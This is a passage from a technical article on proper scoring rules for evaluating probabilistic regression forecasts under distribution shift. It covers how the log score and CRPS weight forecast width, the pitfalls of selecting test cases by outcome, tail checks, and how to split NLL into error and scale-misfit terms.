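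Buchweitz and colleagues show that no nonzero weighting of the CRPS's thresholds makes its penalties symmetric for errors of both location and spread. For positive outcomes, weighting each threshold $x$ by $1/x$ makes the penalties symmetric for errors of spread but asymmetric for errors of location.

### When the log score goes the other way

The log score needs a separate argument, because its excess loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, changes when the forecast and the truth swap places. Buchweitz and colleagues derive a test for exponential families, whose densities have the form $h(x)\,e^{\eta T(x) - A(\eta)}$ with a parameter $\eta$. The excess loss of stating $\theta\eta$ instead of $\eta$ is

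$$A(\theta\eta) - A(\eta) - A'(\eta)(\theta\eta - \eta),$$

the gap between the curve $A$ and its tangent at $\eta$. If $u^3A''(u)$ increases with $u$, overstating $\eta$ costs more than understating it by the same factor. For a normal distribution with a known mean, $\eta$ is proportional to $1/s^2$ and $A(\eta) = -\tfrac12\ln\eta$, so $u^3A''(u) = u/2$, which does increase. Overstating $1/s^2$ means understating the spread, so the narrow forecast loses more.

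The direction reverses for the inverse gamma distribution because $\eta$ is the scale itself. If the speed of one of the courier firm's vans over a fixed distance has a gamma distribution, its travel time has an inverse gamma distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the same whether the firm predicts speeds or times, but doubling the scale of the times halves the scale of the speeds. With a gamma shape parameter of 1, the divergence for speeds is 0.31 when the forecast halves the scale and 0.19 when it doubles it. For times, the divergence is 0.31 for doubling and 0.19 for halving.

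The swapping argument explains why the log score is neutral for the Cauchy distribution, a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. The divergence between two Cauchy distributions with the same centre is symmetric, and stretching both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Predicting a width twice or half the true one therefore lowers the expected log score by the same amount, 0.118.

Count forecasts are another exception. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so overstating the rate also widens the forecast. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the log score penalizes overstating the rate more than understating it by the same factor. For counts, then, the log score doesn't necessarily penalize wide forecasts less than narrow ones.

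### What the theorems leave out

These results assume that the forecast and the true distribution belong to the same family. The results for errors of spread also assume that the forecast is centred correctly. On shifted test points the centre is often wrong, which can change the ordering of the scores.

In the earlier case, where the noise variance is 1 and every mean is too low by 3.87, the NLL is lowest at $s = 4$ and the expected CRPS is lowest at $s = 4.7$. The CRPS usually favours narrow forecasts, but here it favours a wider one than the NLL does. This is because, on a single point, the CRPS is lowest when $s$ is $|r|/0.83$, or about $1.2|r|$, whereas the NLL is lowest when $s$ is $|r|$.

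The interval score gives $s = 2.8$, the value that covers 95% of the outcomes. Moving both ends of the interval outwards by one unit adds 2 to the score of every outcome and subtracts 40 from the score of each outcome still outside, so the two changes balance when 5% of outcomes are outside. This holds for any continuous distribution of errors, as long as the interval stays symmetric around the predicted mean, so the interval score is the right target if coverage is what matters.

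### Tests on epidemics, retail sales and climate

Buchweitz and colleagues checked the asymmetries on three sets of real forecasts. One set, from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, contains weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. In one test, they standardized the outcomes and then gave every forecast the same mean and spread, repeating this over a grid of values. The average CRPS penalized excess spread more than insufficient spread, and the average log score did the opposite, as both do for normal forecasts.

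In another test, they ranked ten leading forecasters under each score without altering the forecasts. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. No forecaster in either group moved in the opposite direction. This is weaker evidence than the grid, because forecasters who differ in width also differ in other ways. In addition, the Hub collects quantiles rather than densities, so the researchers had to attach exponential tails to the forecasts. The log score depends on such choices whenever an outcome falls beyond the outermost quantile.

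The M5 Uncertainty Competition asked teams to forecast nine quantiles of future retail sales. Almost 900 teams competed, and the organisers published forecasts from the best 50. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in these forecasts. When they ranked the teams by the CRPS instead of the log score, those with the widest distributions fell and those with the narrowest rose. The organisers had chosen the 50 by a weighted quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, so the sample may leave out wide forecasts that the log score would have ranked highly.

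The 30 climate models came from the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6). Each supplied 195 simulated monthly temperature maxima, from the summers of 1950 to 2014, at each of 3,055 locations. Replacing forecasts that were too narrow with equally overwide ones improved the log score's divergence for every model. The opposite replacement improved the CRPS's divergence for every model. The forecasts and outcomes did not belong to the same distribution family, so the result suggests that the asymmetries extend beyond the conditions of the theorems.

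### Object detectors that changed rank under shift

Harakeh and Waslander (2021) had already found, in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, that the choice of score can change a ranking under dataset shift. They took three detectors (DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), which draw a box around each object in an image, and extended them to predict a normal distribution over the box's four coordinates. They trained each detector with three losses for the box: the NLL, the energy score, which generalises the CRPS to several dimensions, and an improper loss called direct moment matching.

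They trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on its validation images. To create shifted test sets, they applied 18 kinds of image corruption at three levels of severity, and also took photographs of the same object categories from another collection, OpenImages. They used the overlap between predicted and true boxes to divide accurate boxes from poorly placed ones, and scored the two groups separately.

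For a given detector, the squared errors of the boxes were very similar whichever loss it was trained with, so most of the difference in scores came from the predicted spreads. On accurate boxes in shifted images, DETR trained with the NLL had a better NLL than DETR trained with the energy score, but a much worse energy score. The NLL-trained version predicted wide distributions whether or not the box was accurate. On poorly placed boxes, it did slightly better on the energy score too, so the extra width was warranted there.

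The energy score also had a weakness, since on its own it would have missed the overconfidence of the detectors trained by moment matching. These detectors had the narrowest distributions and much worse NLLs than the detectors trained with the energy score, but their energy scores were similar. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend reporting a local score, which depends only on the density at the outcome, together with a non-local one.

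Training with the NLL did not always produce the excess width. Faster R-CNN, which had the fewest badly misplaced boxes among its training targets, showed none, while DETR, which had the most, showed the largest excess. These detectors are old, but the finding about scores doesn't depend on the architecture.

### Is the log score too severe?

One of the main arguments for the log score is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened. For more than two possible outcomes, it is the only local proper score, apart from rescaled versions of itself. Its supporters argue that a forecast's score should not depend on how the remaining probability was distributed among outcomes that didn't happen.

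In regression this can be a drawback. Suppose two forecasts both give a probability of 0.1 to a delivery time of 23 minutes, but one puts the remaining 0.9 on 24 minutes and the other puts it on 60. If the delivery takes 23 minutes, a customer would surely prefer the first forecast, but both have a log score of 2.30. The CRPS is 0.81 minutes for the first and 29.97 for the second.

The more heated dispute concerns very small probabilities. The log score is infinite if a forecaster gives zero density or probability to something that then happens. Buchweitz and colleagues cite Riccardo Benedetti, who defended this property because it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, however unlikely. Reinhard Selten objected that the score is hypersensitive. Choosing between very small probabilities is difficult, and the choice can be arbitrary if its only purpose is to avoid an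 infinite loss. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a billion scores 6.9 worse than one who gave it one in a million, though neither may have had evidence to distinguish the two probabilities. Under the Brier score, the quadratic score for categories, the difference is negligible.

Selten's objection is particularly strong for normal forecasts, because their extreme tails usually come from a convenient formula rather than from anything the modeller knows. It is stronger still if the data contain errors. Suppose a clerk in the old district enters 200 minutes for a 20-minute trip that both models had predicted correctly. That record adds about 4,052 to model A's total NLL and 453 to model B's. One such error among 5,000 deliveries puts B ahead, even though A has exactly the right spread. Under the CRPS, the error favours B by only 2.3 minutes in total, and about 19% of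 the records would have to be wrong in this way for B to come out ahead.

However, a score that penalizes large errors too lightly can hide dangerous overconfidence. At $s = 1$, the quadratic score is 0.28 whether the residual is 5 or 50, a difference that may matter a great deal to a hospital or an aircraft operator. The CRPS distinguishes between them because it grows in proportion to large residuals, but for the same reason it fails the definition of robustness that Bolin and Wallin (2019) give in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. They propose a robust version and also show that the CRPS gives more weight to cases with large uncertainty, which matters when an evaluator averages over cases of different scale.

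The log score's heavy penalty for outcomes given low probability is therefore most useful when the labels are reliable and the modeller is prepared to justify the forecast's tail probabilities. Many evaluations under shift meet neither condition, and the log score alone is a poor basis for ranking models in those cases.

### Which pair of scores to report

A general comparison of regression models should report both the NLL and the CRPS. If the same model scores better on both, the result is less likely to depend on how the score penalises width. If a wider model scores better on the NLL and a narrower one on the CRPS, the evaluator has to decide whether predictions that are too wide or too narrow would be worse in use. The NLL requires a density, so the Dawid-Sebastiani score can replace it when a forecast is available only as samples.

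Intervals that users will act on, such as a delivery window quoted to customers, should be evaluated with both the interval score at the quoted level and the CRPS. The interval score targets the coverage promised to users, and the CRPS accounts for the rest of the distribution.

When false certainty is the main danger and the labels are clean, the NLL should be the primary score, with the CRPS as a secondary score to measure the penalty for extra width in the units of the outcome. When the labels may contain errors, the CRPS should be primary and the NLL secondary. The quadratic score can serve as a further check against outliers, but it shouldn't be the main score on a shifted set because a very vague forecast can easily beat an overconfident one.

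For a model that supplies only a mean and a variance, using both the Dawid-Sebastiani score and the squared error helps to distinguish a bad spread from a bad mean. In Lindgren's experiment, letting the spread vary with the input lowered the squared error on the test points only from 7.39 to 6.99, so most of the improvement in NLL, and hence in the Dawid-Sebastiani score, came from the spread.

The usual scoring rules for classifiers are the log score and the Brier score. The log score uses only the probability of the correct class, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, its log score is 0.69 however the rest is divided. Its Brier score is 0.50 if the rest is all on one wrong class and 0.28 if it is spread evenly over all nine.

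If the classifier's probabilities feed a particular decision, the loss from that decision should guide the choice of scoring rule. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer when uncertain. They argue that the scoring rule behind the uncertainty measure should ideally match the loss on the cases the classifier answers. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, they found that a measure derived from the log score worked best.

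## Choosing the shifted test points without breaking the score

Even a proper score can reward a wrong forecast if the evaluator selects test cases by their outcomes. Suppose the courier firm wants to test its models on difficult deliveries. It could pick trips longer than 10 km or trips that took over an hour. The firm knows a trip's distance before the van leaves, so a proper score stays proper on the trips over 10 km. It learns the duration only afterwards, and on the trips that took over an hour, the true distribution no longer has the best expected score.

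### Why selecting by outcome changes the best forecast

Let $g(y \mid x)$ be the true density of outcome $y$ at input $x$, let $f(y \mid x)$ be the forecast, and let $w(x, y)$ be the probability that the evaluator keeps a case. At input $x$, the kept cases contribute

$$\int w(x,y)\,g(y \mid x)\,\bigl[-\ln f(y \mid x)\bigr]\,dy$$

to the expected NLL. Dividing by $C(x) = \int w(x,z)\,g(z \mid x)\,dz$ doesn't change which forecast minimises this, and it turns the integral into the expected NLL for outcomes with density

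$$h(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,g(y \mid x)}{C(x)}.$$

The log score is strictly proper, so the forecast with the best expected score is $h$, the distribution of $y$ given $x$ among the points the evaluator keeps. If the probability of keeping a point, $w$, depends only on $x$, it cancels and $h$ equals $g$, the distribution of $y$ given $x$ before selection. If $w$ depends on $y$, the best forecast exaggerates the probability of the outcomes that the evaluator tends to keep.

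The same argument applies to any strictly proper score. The result for outcome-based weights comes from Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). Selecting by residual has the same effect, because the residual determines the outcome for a given predicted mean.

The evaluator may also select test points by a variable that isn't an input to the model, as long as its value is known before the outcome. If the firm tests on icy days and the model has no weather data, the best forecast for a trip is the distribution of delivery times on icy days for trips with the same inputs. The score is proper for the selected trips, even though the distribution of delivery times given the model's inputs has changed, which is a conditional shift.

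Selecting test points by the competing forecasts needs more care than selecting by other prior information. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only when at least one of them predicts 20 mm or more. The second system's developers see the first system's forecast before issuing their own. If they expect a forecast of 20 mm to score better than the first system's, they can issue exactly 20 mm and bring the case into the test, however much rain they actually expect. If only the first system's forecasts determine the selection, its developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. An evaluator who wants to select by forecast should therefore freeze the models first or select using a model that isn't competing.

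### A true forecast that loses

Suppose every outcome comes from a standard normal distribution, but the evaluator scores only outcomes more than 2 units from zero, which are about 4.6% of the total. Their mean square is 5.75, so the true forecast has an NLL of $0.92 + 5.75/2 = 3.79$ on them. The best normal forecast centred on zero for these outcomes has standard deviation $s = \sqrt{5.75} \approx 2.4$ and an NLL of 2.29.

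The optimum $h$ does even better. It keeps only the tails of the normal distribution below −2 and above 2, and scales them up to a total probability of 1. Its NLL on the selected outcomes is 0.70, although it gives no probability to the range that contains 95% of all outcomes. Replacing the log score with the CRPS doesn't help, since the wider forecast still scores better than the true one on the selected outcomes (1.44 versus 1.82).

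### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, so a forecaster who always predicts one can look better than a careful one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and tested it by simulation. The set-up resembles the earlier simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, but $\mu$ now has variance ⅓ and the outcome has variance ⅔ around it. The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$, like the ideal forecaster in the earlier simulation. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts the long-run distribution, like the climatological forecaster. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to the mean of the perfect forecast.

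| Forecaster | NLL, all outcomes | NLL, largest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the largest ones. A forecaster could also score best on the largest outcomes by widening its predictions. The perfect forecast's mean squared error on those outcomes was 2.12, so raising its variance from 0.67 to 2.12 would lower its NLL there to about 1.79, better than the extremist's. Over all outcomes, the widened forecast would have an NLL of about 1.45, slightly worse than that of the forecaster who doesn't know $\mu$.

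The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made $\mu$ account for most of the variation in the outcomes, the perfect forecaster kept its lead even on the largest outcomes. The problem is likely to be near its worst in evaluations under shift, because models usually predict poorly on shifted data.

Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in real economic forecasts. They compared four models of quarterly US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One was an autoregression (AR), which predicts a series from its own past values and assumes constant volatility. Another, AR-TVP-SV, lets the coefficients and the volatility change over time. The other two extend these models to several economic series at once.

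Over all quarters, AR-TVP-SV had the best CRPS and log score for both variables, one and four quarters ahead. For growth one quarter ahead, its NLL was 0.833 and the simple model's was 1.044. Lerch and colleagues then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total. On these quarters, the simple model scored better, with an NLL of 1.626 against 2.016 one quarter ahead and 2.010 against 3.323 four quarters ahead. The constant-volatility models generally had wider prediction intervals, so we would expect these reversals if the selection favored wider predictions.

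Selecting the quarters with the highest inflation in the same way produced an even odder result, in which all four models seemed to predict the current quarter less well than a quarter a year ahead. The simple model's CRPS, for example, was 0.214 for the current quarter and 0.157 for the quarter a year ahead.

Selecting test points by their outcomes can also mislead an evaluator who only checks for bias. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket whose sales forecasts are exactly calibrated. Every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because its predicted average sale was above zero. The best sellers tend to have been under-forecast. Tichy recommends grouping the items by predicted sales and comparing the average outcome in each group with the prediction, since a calibrated forecast passes that test.

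### Scores that emphasise extreme outcomes

An evaluator who cares most about extreme outcomes can keep every test case and change the score instead. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS,

$$\text{twCRPS} = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The weight $w(z)$ depends on the threshold $z$ at which the score compares the forecast with the outcome, not on the outcome itself, so the score remains proper. Setting $w(z) = 1$ above some value $q$ and 0 below it restricts attention to the upper tail. *Weighted scoring rules*, a page of the scoringrules software documentation, explains that a convenient way to calculate the score is to transform the forecast and the outcome and then take the ordinary CRPS. For the upper tail, this means replacing any forecast sample or outcome below $q$ with $q$.

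Taggart shows that if several weight functions add up to 1 at every threshold, the corresponding scores add up to the ordinary CRPS. An evaluator can therefore report how much of a model's CRPS comes from each part of the range.

For the log score, the repair comes from Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*. They point out that simply weighting the log-likelihood by outcome favours forecasts that put more probability in the region of interest. For a region $A$, their censored likelihood score, written so that lower is better, is

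$$\text{CSL} = \begin{cases} -\ln f(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in } A,\\ -\ln\bigl(1 - P_f(A)\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P_f(A)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to the region. Outcomes in the region get the ordinary NLL. For any other outcome, the score uses only the probability that the forecast gave to landing outside the region.

Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which is $-\ln\bigl(f(y)/P_f(A)\bigr)$ for outcomes in the region and zero otherwise. It measures the shape of the forecast within the region but does not depend on how much probability the forecast puts there. A forecast with the right shape but ten times too much probability in the region gets the same score as the true distribution, so the censored score is usually better for detecting excess width.

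The table applies these scores to the earlier example, with everything more than 2 units from zero as the region of interest.

| Score | True forecast, $s = 1$ | Wider forecast, $s = 2.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, extreme outcomes only | 3.79 | 2.29 |
| CRPS, extreme outcomes only | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| NLL, all outcomes | 1.42 | 1.88 |
| Censored likelihood, all outcomes | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Conditional likelihood, all outcomes | 0.032 | 0.063 |
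| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes | 0.017 | 0.072 |

The true forecast does better whenever the score includes all the outcomes. Under the censored score, the wider forecast still does better on the extreme outcomes, but it assigns them a 40% probability, so each of the other outcomes adds 0.52 to its total, compared with 0.05 for the true forecast.

The proper weighted scores also restored the correct ranking in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With all the weight on outcomes above 1.64, the censored score was 0.164 for the perfect forecaster and 2.205 for the extremist. In the economic data, AR-TVP-SV again scored better than the simple model for low growth one quarter ahead, with a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.052 against 0.062. However, the evidence for differences between models was generally weaker than under the ordinary CRPS.

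Weighted scores can also be unreliable if few outcomes fall in the region. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 and the censored score uses the region beyond ±4. With 20 test outcomes, the chance that none falls there is 39%. In that case, the true forecast scores 0.047 per case and a forecast with $s = 1$ scores almost zero, so the overconfident forecast gets the better score. Lerch and colleagues observed the same failure in simulations with 100 test cases. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score increasingly favoured a light-tailed forecast over a better one with heavier tails.

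They also found that weighting often made it harder to distinguish a true forecast from a false one. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem on statistical tests, implies that the most powerful test uses the ordinary log-likelihood ratio. Evaluators should therefore choose shifted test points by their inputs and judge forecasts on them mainly by the ordinary scores, adding a weighted score if extreme outcomes especially matter.

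### What scores can't reveal about tails

No proper score, weighted or not, can reliably detect a forecast whose far tail is wrong. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this by mixing the true distribution $G$ with a small share $\lambda$ of a heavier-tailed distribution $F$. The mixture's far tail is heavier than the truth's however small $\lambda$ is. But its expected score exceeds the best possible one by at most

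$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl(\text{expected score of } G \text{ under } F \;-\; \text{expected score of } F \text{ under } F\bigr),$$

which approaches zero as $\lambda$ does. The proof assumes that these expected scores are finite.

A forecast with a badly wrong tail can have an expected log score close to that of the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% that distribution and 0.1% a Cauchy distribution. The forecast density is never below 99.9% of the true density, so its expected NLL is at most 0.001 worse. Yet the forecast probability of an outcome more than 10 units from zero is about one in 16,000, while the true probability is around $10^{-23}$.

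Scores can still be useful for rare events. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and suitable scores exist for such quantities. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating rare events can take a large sample even with a suitable score.

Using several scores doesn't remove the theoretical limit either, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They propose two direct checks above a high threshold $t$. The first is the occurrence ratio,

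$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \bigl(1 - F_i(t)\bigr)},$$

where the sum runs over all cases and gives the number of exceedances that the forecasts implied. A value above 1 means that the forecasts made extreme outcomes too unlikely, and a value below 1 means the opposite. In the earlier example, counting outcomes on both sides, the forecast with $s = 2.4$ has a ratio of about 0.11, since it predicts nine times too many outcomes beyond ±2.

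The second check is severity. For each outcome above $t$, the evaluator calculates

$$\frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)},$$

which is the outcome's percentile within the part of the forecast above $t$. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The check uses only extreme outcomes, but it is safe because it also conditions the forecast on exceeding the threshold. Both checks are necessary, since a forecast can have the right number of extreme outcomes and the wrong sizes, or the reverse.

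Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts using two distributions, a logistic and a generalised extreme value distribution. The logistic forecasts had about 1% better CRPS, and both sets looked far better calibrated than the raw forecasts. But the logistic forecasts had tails that were much too light for heavy rain, and they failed both checks decisively at 10 and 15 mm. The extreme value forecasts did much better, though not perfectly. At 5 mm, for example, a formal test rejected their predicted severity. The formal tests treat the cases as independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

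A forecast that always uses the long-run distribution of outcomes can pass these checks overall, so Allen and colleagues recommend repeating them within groups of cases with similar inputs.

### Filters that select by outcome

**Trimming large residuals.** Deleting the largest residuals favours narrow forecasts. In the earlier mixed test set of 95% ordinary and 5% outlying points, the best single predicted spread was 1.48. If the residuals in each group are normal with mean zero, deleting every one larger than 3 in absolute value removes about 3% of cases and lowers the best spread to 1.01. A model that predicts 1 everywhere then looks almost ideal, although it is far too narrow on the outlying group. Dropping the worst few per cent of the NLLs has much the same effect, and also scores each model on different cases.

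**Suspected label errors.** A recorded delivery time of 200 minutes may be a typing error or the result of a real breakdown. If the breakdown was real, deleting the record because its residual is large removes evidence that a forecast is too narrow. The firm should check a sample of records chosen without regard to their residuals, or compare all the records with an independent source such as the vans' GPS logs. Removing every record from a faulty scanner is also safe if the fault was unrelated to how long the deliveries took.

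The firm can delete impossible values, such as a negative delivery time. This is selection by outcome, but it leaves the true distribution unchanged because no real delivery could have such a value. If checking every case is too expensive, the firm can check the large residuals of all the models and correct any errors it finds without deleting the cases. This will miss errors that happen to fall near a prediction.

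**Test sets built from a model's failures.** Suppose two equally good models both predict $s = 1$, and their errors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. If an evaluator keeps only the cases where the first model's error exceeds 2, the first model has an NLL of 3.79 and the second has 2.01. The second model looks better only because the evaluator selected cases by the first model's errors. Selecting them by the second model's errors would reverse the result.

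Such failures are still useful for finding where a model is weak. If many of them involve night deliveries in the rain, the firm can collect a new test set of such deliveries, including those the model predicts well.

Evaluators often group results by outcome, for example into short, medium and long delivery times. Even a perfect forecast can look overconfident in the extreme groups. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's 95% intervals cover 95% of all outcomes but only about 67% of the largest 5%.

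This affects one of the datasets used by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They report coverage for jet engines within bands of remaining useful life, the quantity that the models predict, because maintenance decisions matter most near the end of an engine's life. But low coverage in one of those bands doesn't by itself show that a model is miscalibrated. Bands of *predicted* remaining life would avoid the problem, since an engineer knows the prediction when deciding on maintenance.

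### Building graded shifts

An evaluator can vary the strength of the shift along a measured variable to see whether a model's performance declines gradually or collapses at some point, which a single shifted test set can't show. Lawal and colleagues did this for seven engineering datasets. Where the dataset allowed it, they chose a shift variable $v$, such as the age of a concrete specimen or the air temperature at a power plant, and created three conditions.

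1. In the *in-distribution* condition, they took only the cases with $v$ below a threshold and split them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. In the *soft shift*, they assigned each case in the full dataset to the training side with probability $1/(1 + e^{kz})$, where $z$ is the standardised value of $v$ and $k = 1.5$. The remaining cases formed the shifted test set.
3. In the *hard shift*, they trained on cases below the threshold and tested on cases above it. For concrete, the models trained on specimens up to 28 days old and had to predict the strength of older ones.

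Under the soft shift, a case with an average value of $v$ has a 50% chance of going to the training side. The chance falls to 18% at one standard deviation above the average and 5% at two. The test set therefore has mostly high values of $v$, but its range still overlaps with that of the training set. The ratio of test density to training density is proportional to $e^{kz}$, so the evaluator knows exactly how strong the shift is. Setting $k$ to zero gives a random split, and raising it in steps gives increasingly severe shifts.

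If $v$ is one of the model's inputs, the soft shift is a pure covariate shift, because the assignment doesn't depend on the outcome. But changing $k$ also changes the training set, so the evaluator has to refit every model, and a worse score may partly reflect worse training data. A simpler design keeps one training set and varies only how far the test cases are shifted. The courier firm could train on trips of up to 10 km, then test the same fitted models on trips of 10–15, 15–20 and 20–40 km.

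Each band needs enough cases to support a conclusion. Lawal and colleagues required at least 15 test points before a group could count towards their worst-group coverage. With 15 points, one miss changes the coverage by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences between bands mean little.

Time is another natural shift variable, since the date of a case is known in advance. The evaluator trains on data up to a cut-off date and tests on successive later periods. Such a test usually mixes covariate and conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues, for example, trained on air-quality readings from before 1 December 2004 and tested on those from that date onwards. For any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the later readings lay outside the earlier range, but winter conditions and ageing sensors had changed how the readings related to the true carbon monoxide level.

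Related cases should stay on the same side of a random split. Lawal and colleagues kept all the readings from each jet engine together, because neighbouring readings are very similar. Deliveries on the same day share the same traffic, so the courier firm should split its in-distribution data by whole days.

The evaluator also has to choose the thresholds and dates without looking at the outcomes. The score stays proper if the firm tests on December because it comes after the training period. But if the firm chooses December because deliveries ran unusually late that month, it has selected by outcome, even though the test set looks like an ordinary split by date.

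## Telling a model that detects shift from one that is wide everywhere

Selecting shifted test points by their inputs keeps the score proper, but a model can still score well on those points for two reasons. It may widen its predictions where the inputs differ from the training data, or it may make wide predictions everywhere. Both can give the same NLL on the shifted points, so telling them apart requires the in-distribution score and a few extra calculations.

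### Four models on two test sets

Suppose four regression models forecast normal distributions for an in-distribution test set and a shifted one. On the in-distribution set, all four have a mean squared error (MSE) of 1. On the shifted set, the MSE rises to 16 for three of them but only to 4 for the fourth, the "better-mean" model.

| Model | $s$, in-distribution | $s$, shifted | MSE, shifted | NLL, in-distribution | NLL, shifted |
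|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.42 | 8.92 |
| Wide | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1.42 | 2.81 |
| Better-mean | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.92 |

The wide and adaptive models tie on the shifted set because their forecasts there are equally good, so more shifted data wouldn't separate them. Their log-likelihoods differ only on the in-distribution set, by 0.92, because the wide model's intervals there are four times as wide as they need to be.

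The shifted NLL also ranks the wide model above the better-mean model, even though the better-mean model has a quarter of the squared error. This ranking is partly justified, since the better-mean model is overconfident. If its errors are normal, its 95% intervals contain only 67% of the shifted outcomes. But widening its predictions to $s = 2$ on the shifted inputs would correct this and lower its NLL there to 2.11, whereas no constant width can bring the wide model's NLL below 2.81.

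If the two test sets are pooled into one average, the models' ranking depends on the share of shifted points. The wide model's NLL is 0.92 higher than the narrow model's per in-distribution point and 6.11 lower per shifted point, so its pooled NLL is lower once more than 13% of the points are shifted. At 13%, both models score 2.40. On the same data, a constant $s$ of 1.72 would score 1.96 and the adaptive model scores 1.60, so neither of the tied models is a good choice.

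With equal numbers of shifted and in-distribution points, the adaptive model averages 2.11 and the better-mean model 2.17. A reader can't tell from these nearly equal scores that one model has well-chosen widths and the other has more accurate means.

### Separating error from width

For a normal forecast with a constant $s$, the NLL splits exactly into two terms:

$$\text{NLL} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\text{MSE})}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{MSE}}{s^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\text{MSE}}{s^2}\right)}_{\text{scale misfit}}.$$

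The error term is the NLL that the model would have if $s$ equalled its root mean squared error, so it depends only on the predicted means. The scale misfit is the amount that the model's actual $s$ adds to this NLL, which is zero when $s^2$ equals the MSE and positive otherwise. For each test set, an evaluator computes the error term from the MSE and subtracts it from the NLL to get the scale misfit.

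| Model | Error, in-distribution | Misfit, in-distribution | Error, shifted | Misfit, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.42 | 0 | 2.81 | 6.11 |
| Wide | 1.42 | 0.92 | 2.81 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1.42 | 0 | 2.81 | 0 |
| Better-mean | 1.42 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.81 |

On the shifted set, the better-mean model gains 0.69 from its smaller errors and loses 0.81 because its widths don't match those errors. The wide model has a misfit only on the in-distribution set. The misfit doesn't show whether $s$ is too large or too small, but the ratio $\text{MSE}/s^2$ does. This ratio is 16 for the narrow model on the shifted set and 1/16 for the wide model on the in-distribution set.

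When $s$ varies between cases, the mean squared standardised residual, $\overline{z^2}$, replaces this ratio. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) writes the Gaussian NLL as half the sum of $\overline{z^2}$ (the calibration term), the average of $\ln s^2$ (the sharpness term) and a constant. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) adds that, when the widths are fixed, testing the NLL is equivalent to testing $\overline{z^2}$.

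A model can predict poorly and still have $\overline{z^2}$ near 1. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) recommends squared standardised residuals because they measure uncertainty separately from accuracy, so even poor predictions can have perfectly realistic uncertainties. The wide model has $\overline{z^2} = 1$ on the shifted set despite its large errors.

Some published NLLs measure only prediction error. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026), a study of models that fill in hidden gene-expression values, calculates its main NLLs from the MSE by setting the variance equal to the MSE, and labels them as derived. These values are squared error on a different scale, so they contain no information about a model's predicted uncertainty. On a shifted test set, this calculation would give the narrow and wide models identical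 scores.

The split also explains why test log-likelihood and squared error can disagree, as they did in the noisy sine wave example from Deshpande and colleagues. The error term is 0.38 for the model that recovered the wave and 1.11 for the one that missed it. If the accurate model's fixed noise variance of 1.6 was its whole predicted variance, its scale misfit was 0.81 and its NLL was 1.19, slightly worse than the inaccurate model could achieve with a well-chosen constant width. Correcting the variance alone would have lowered the accurate model's NLL to 0.38.

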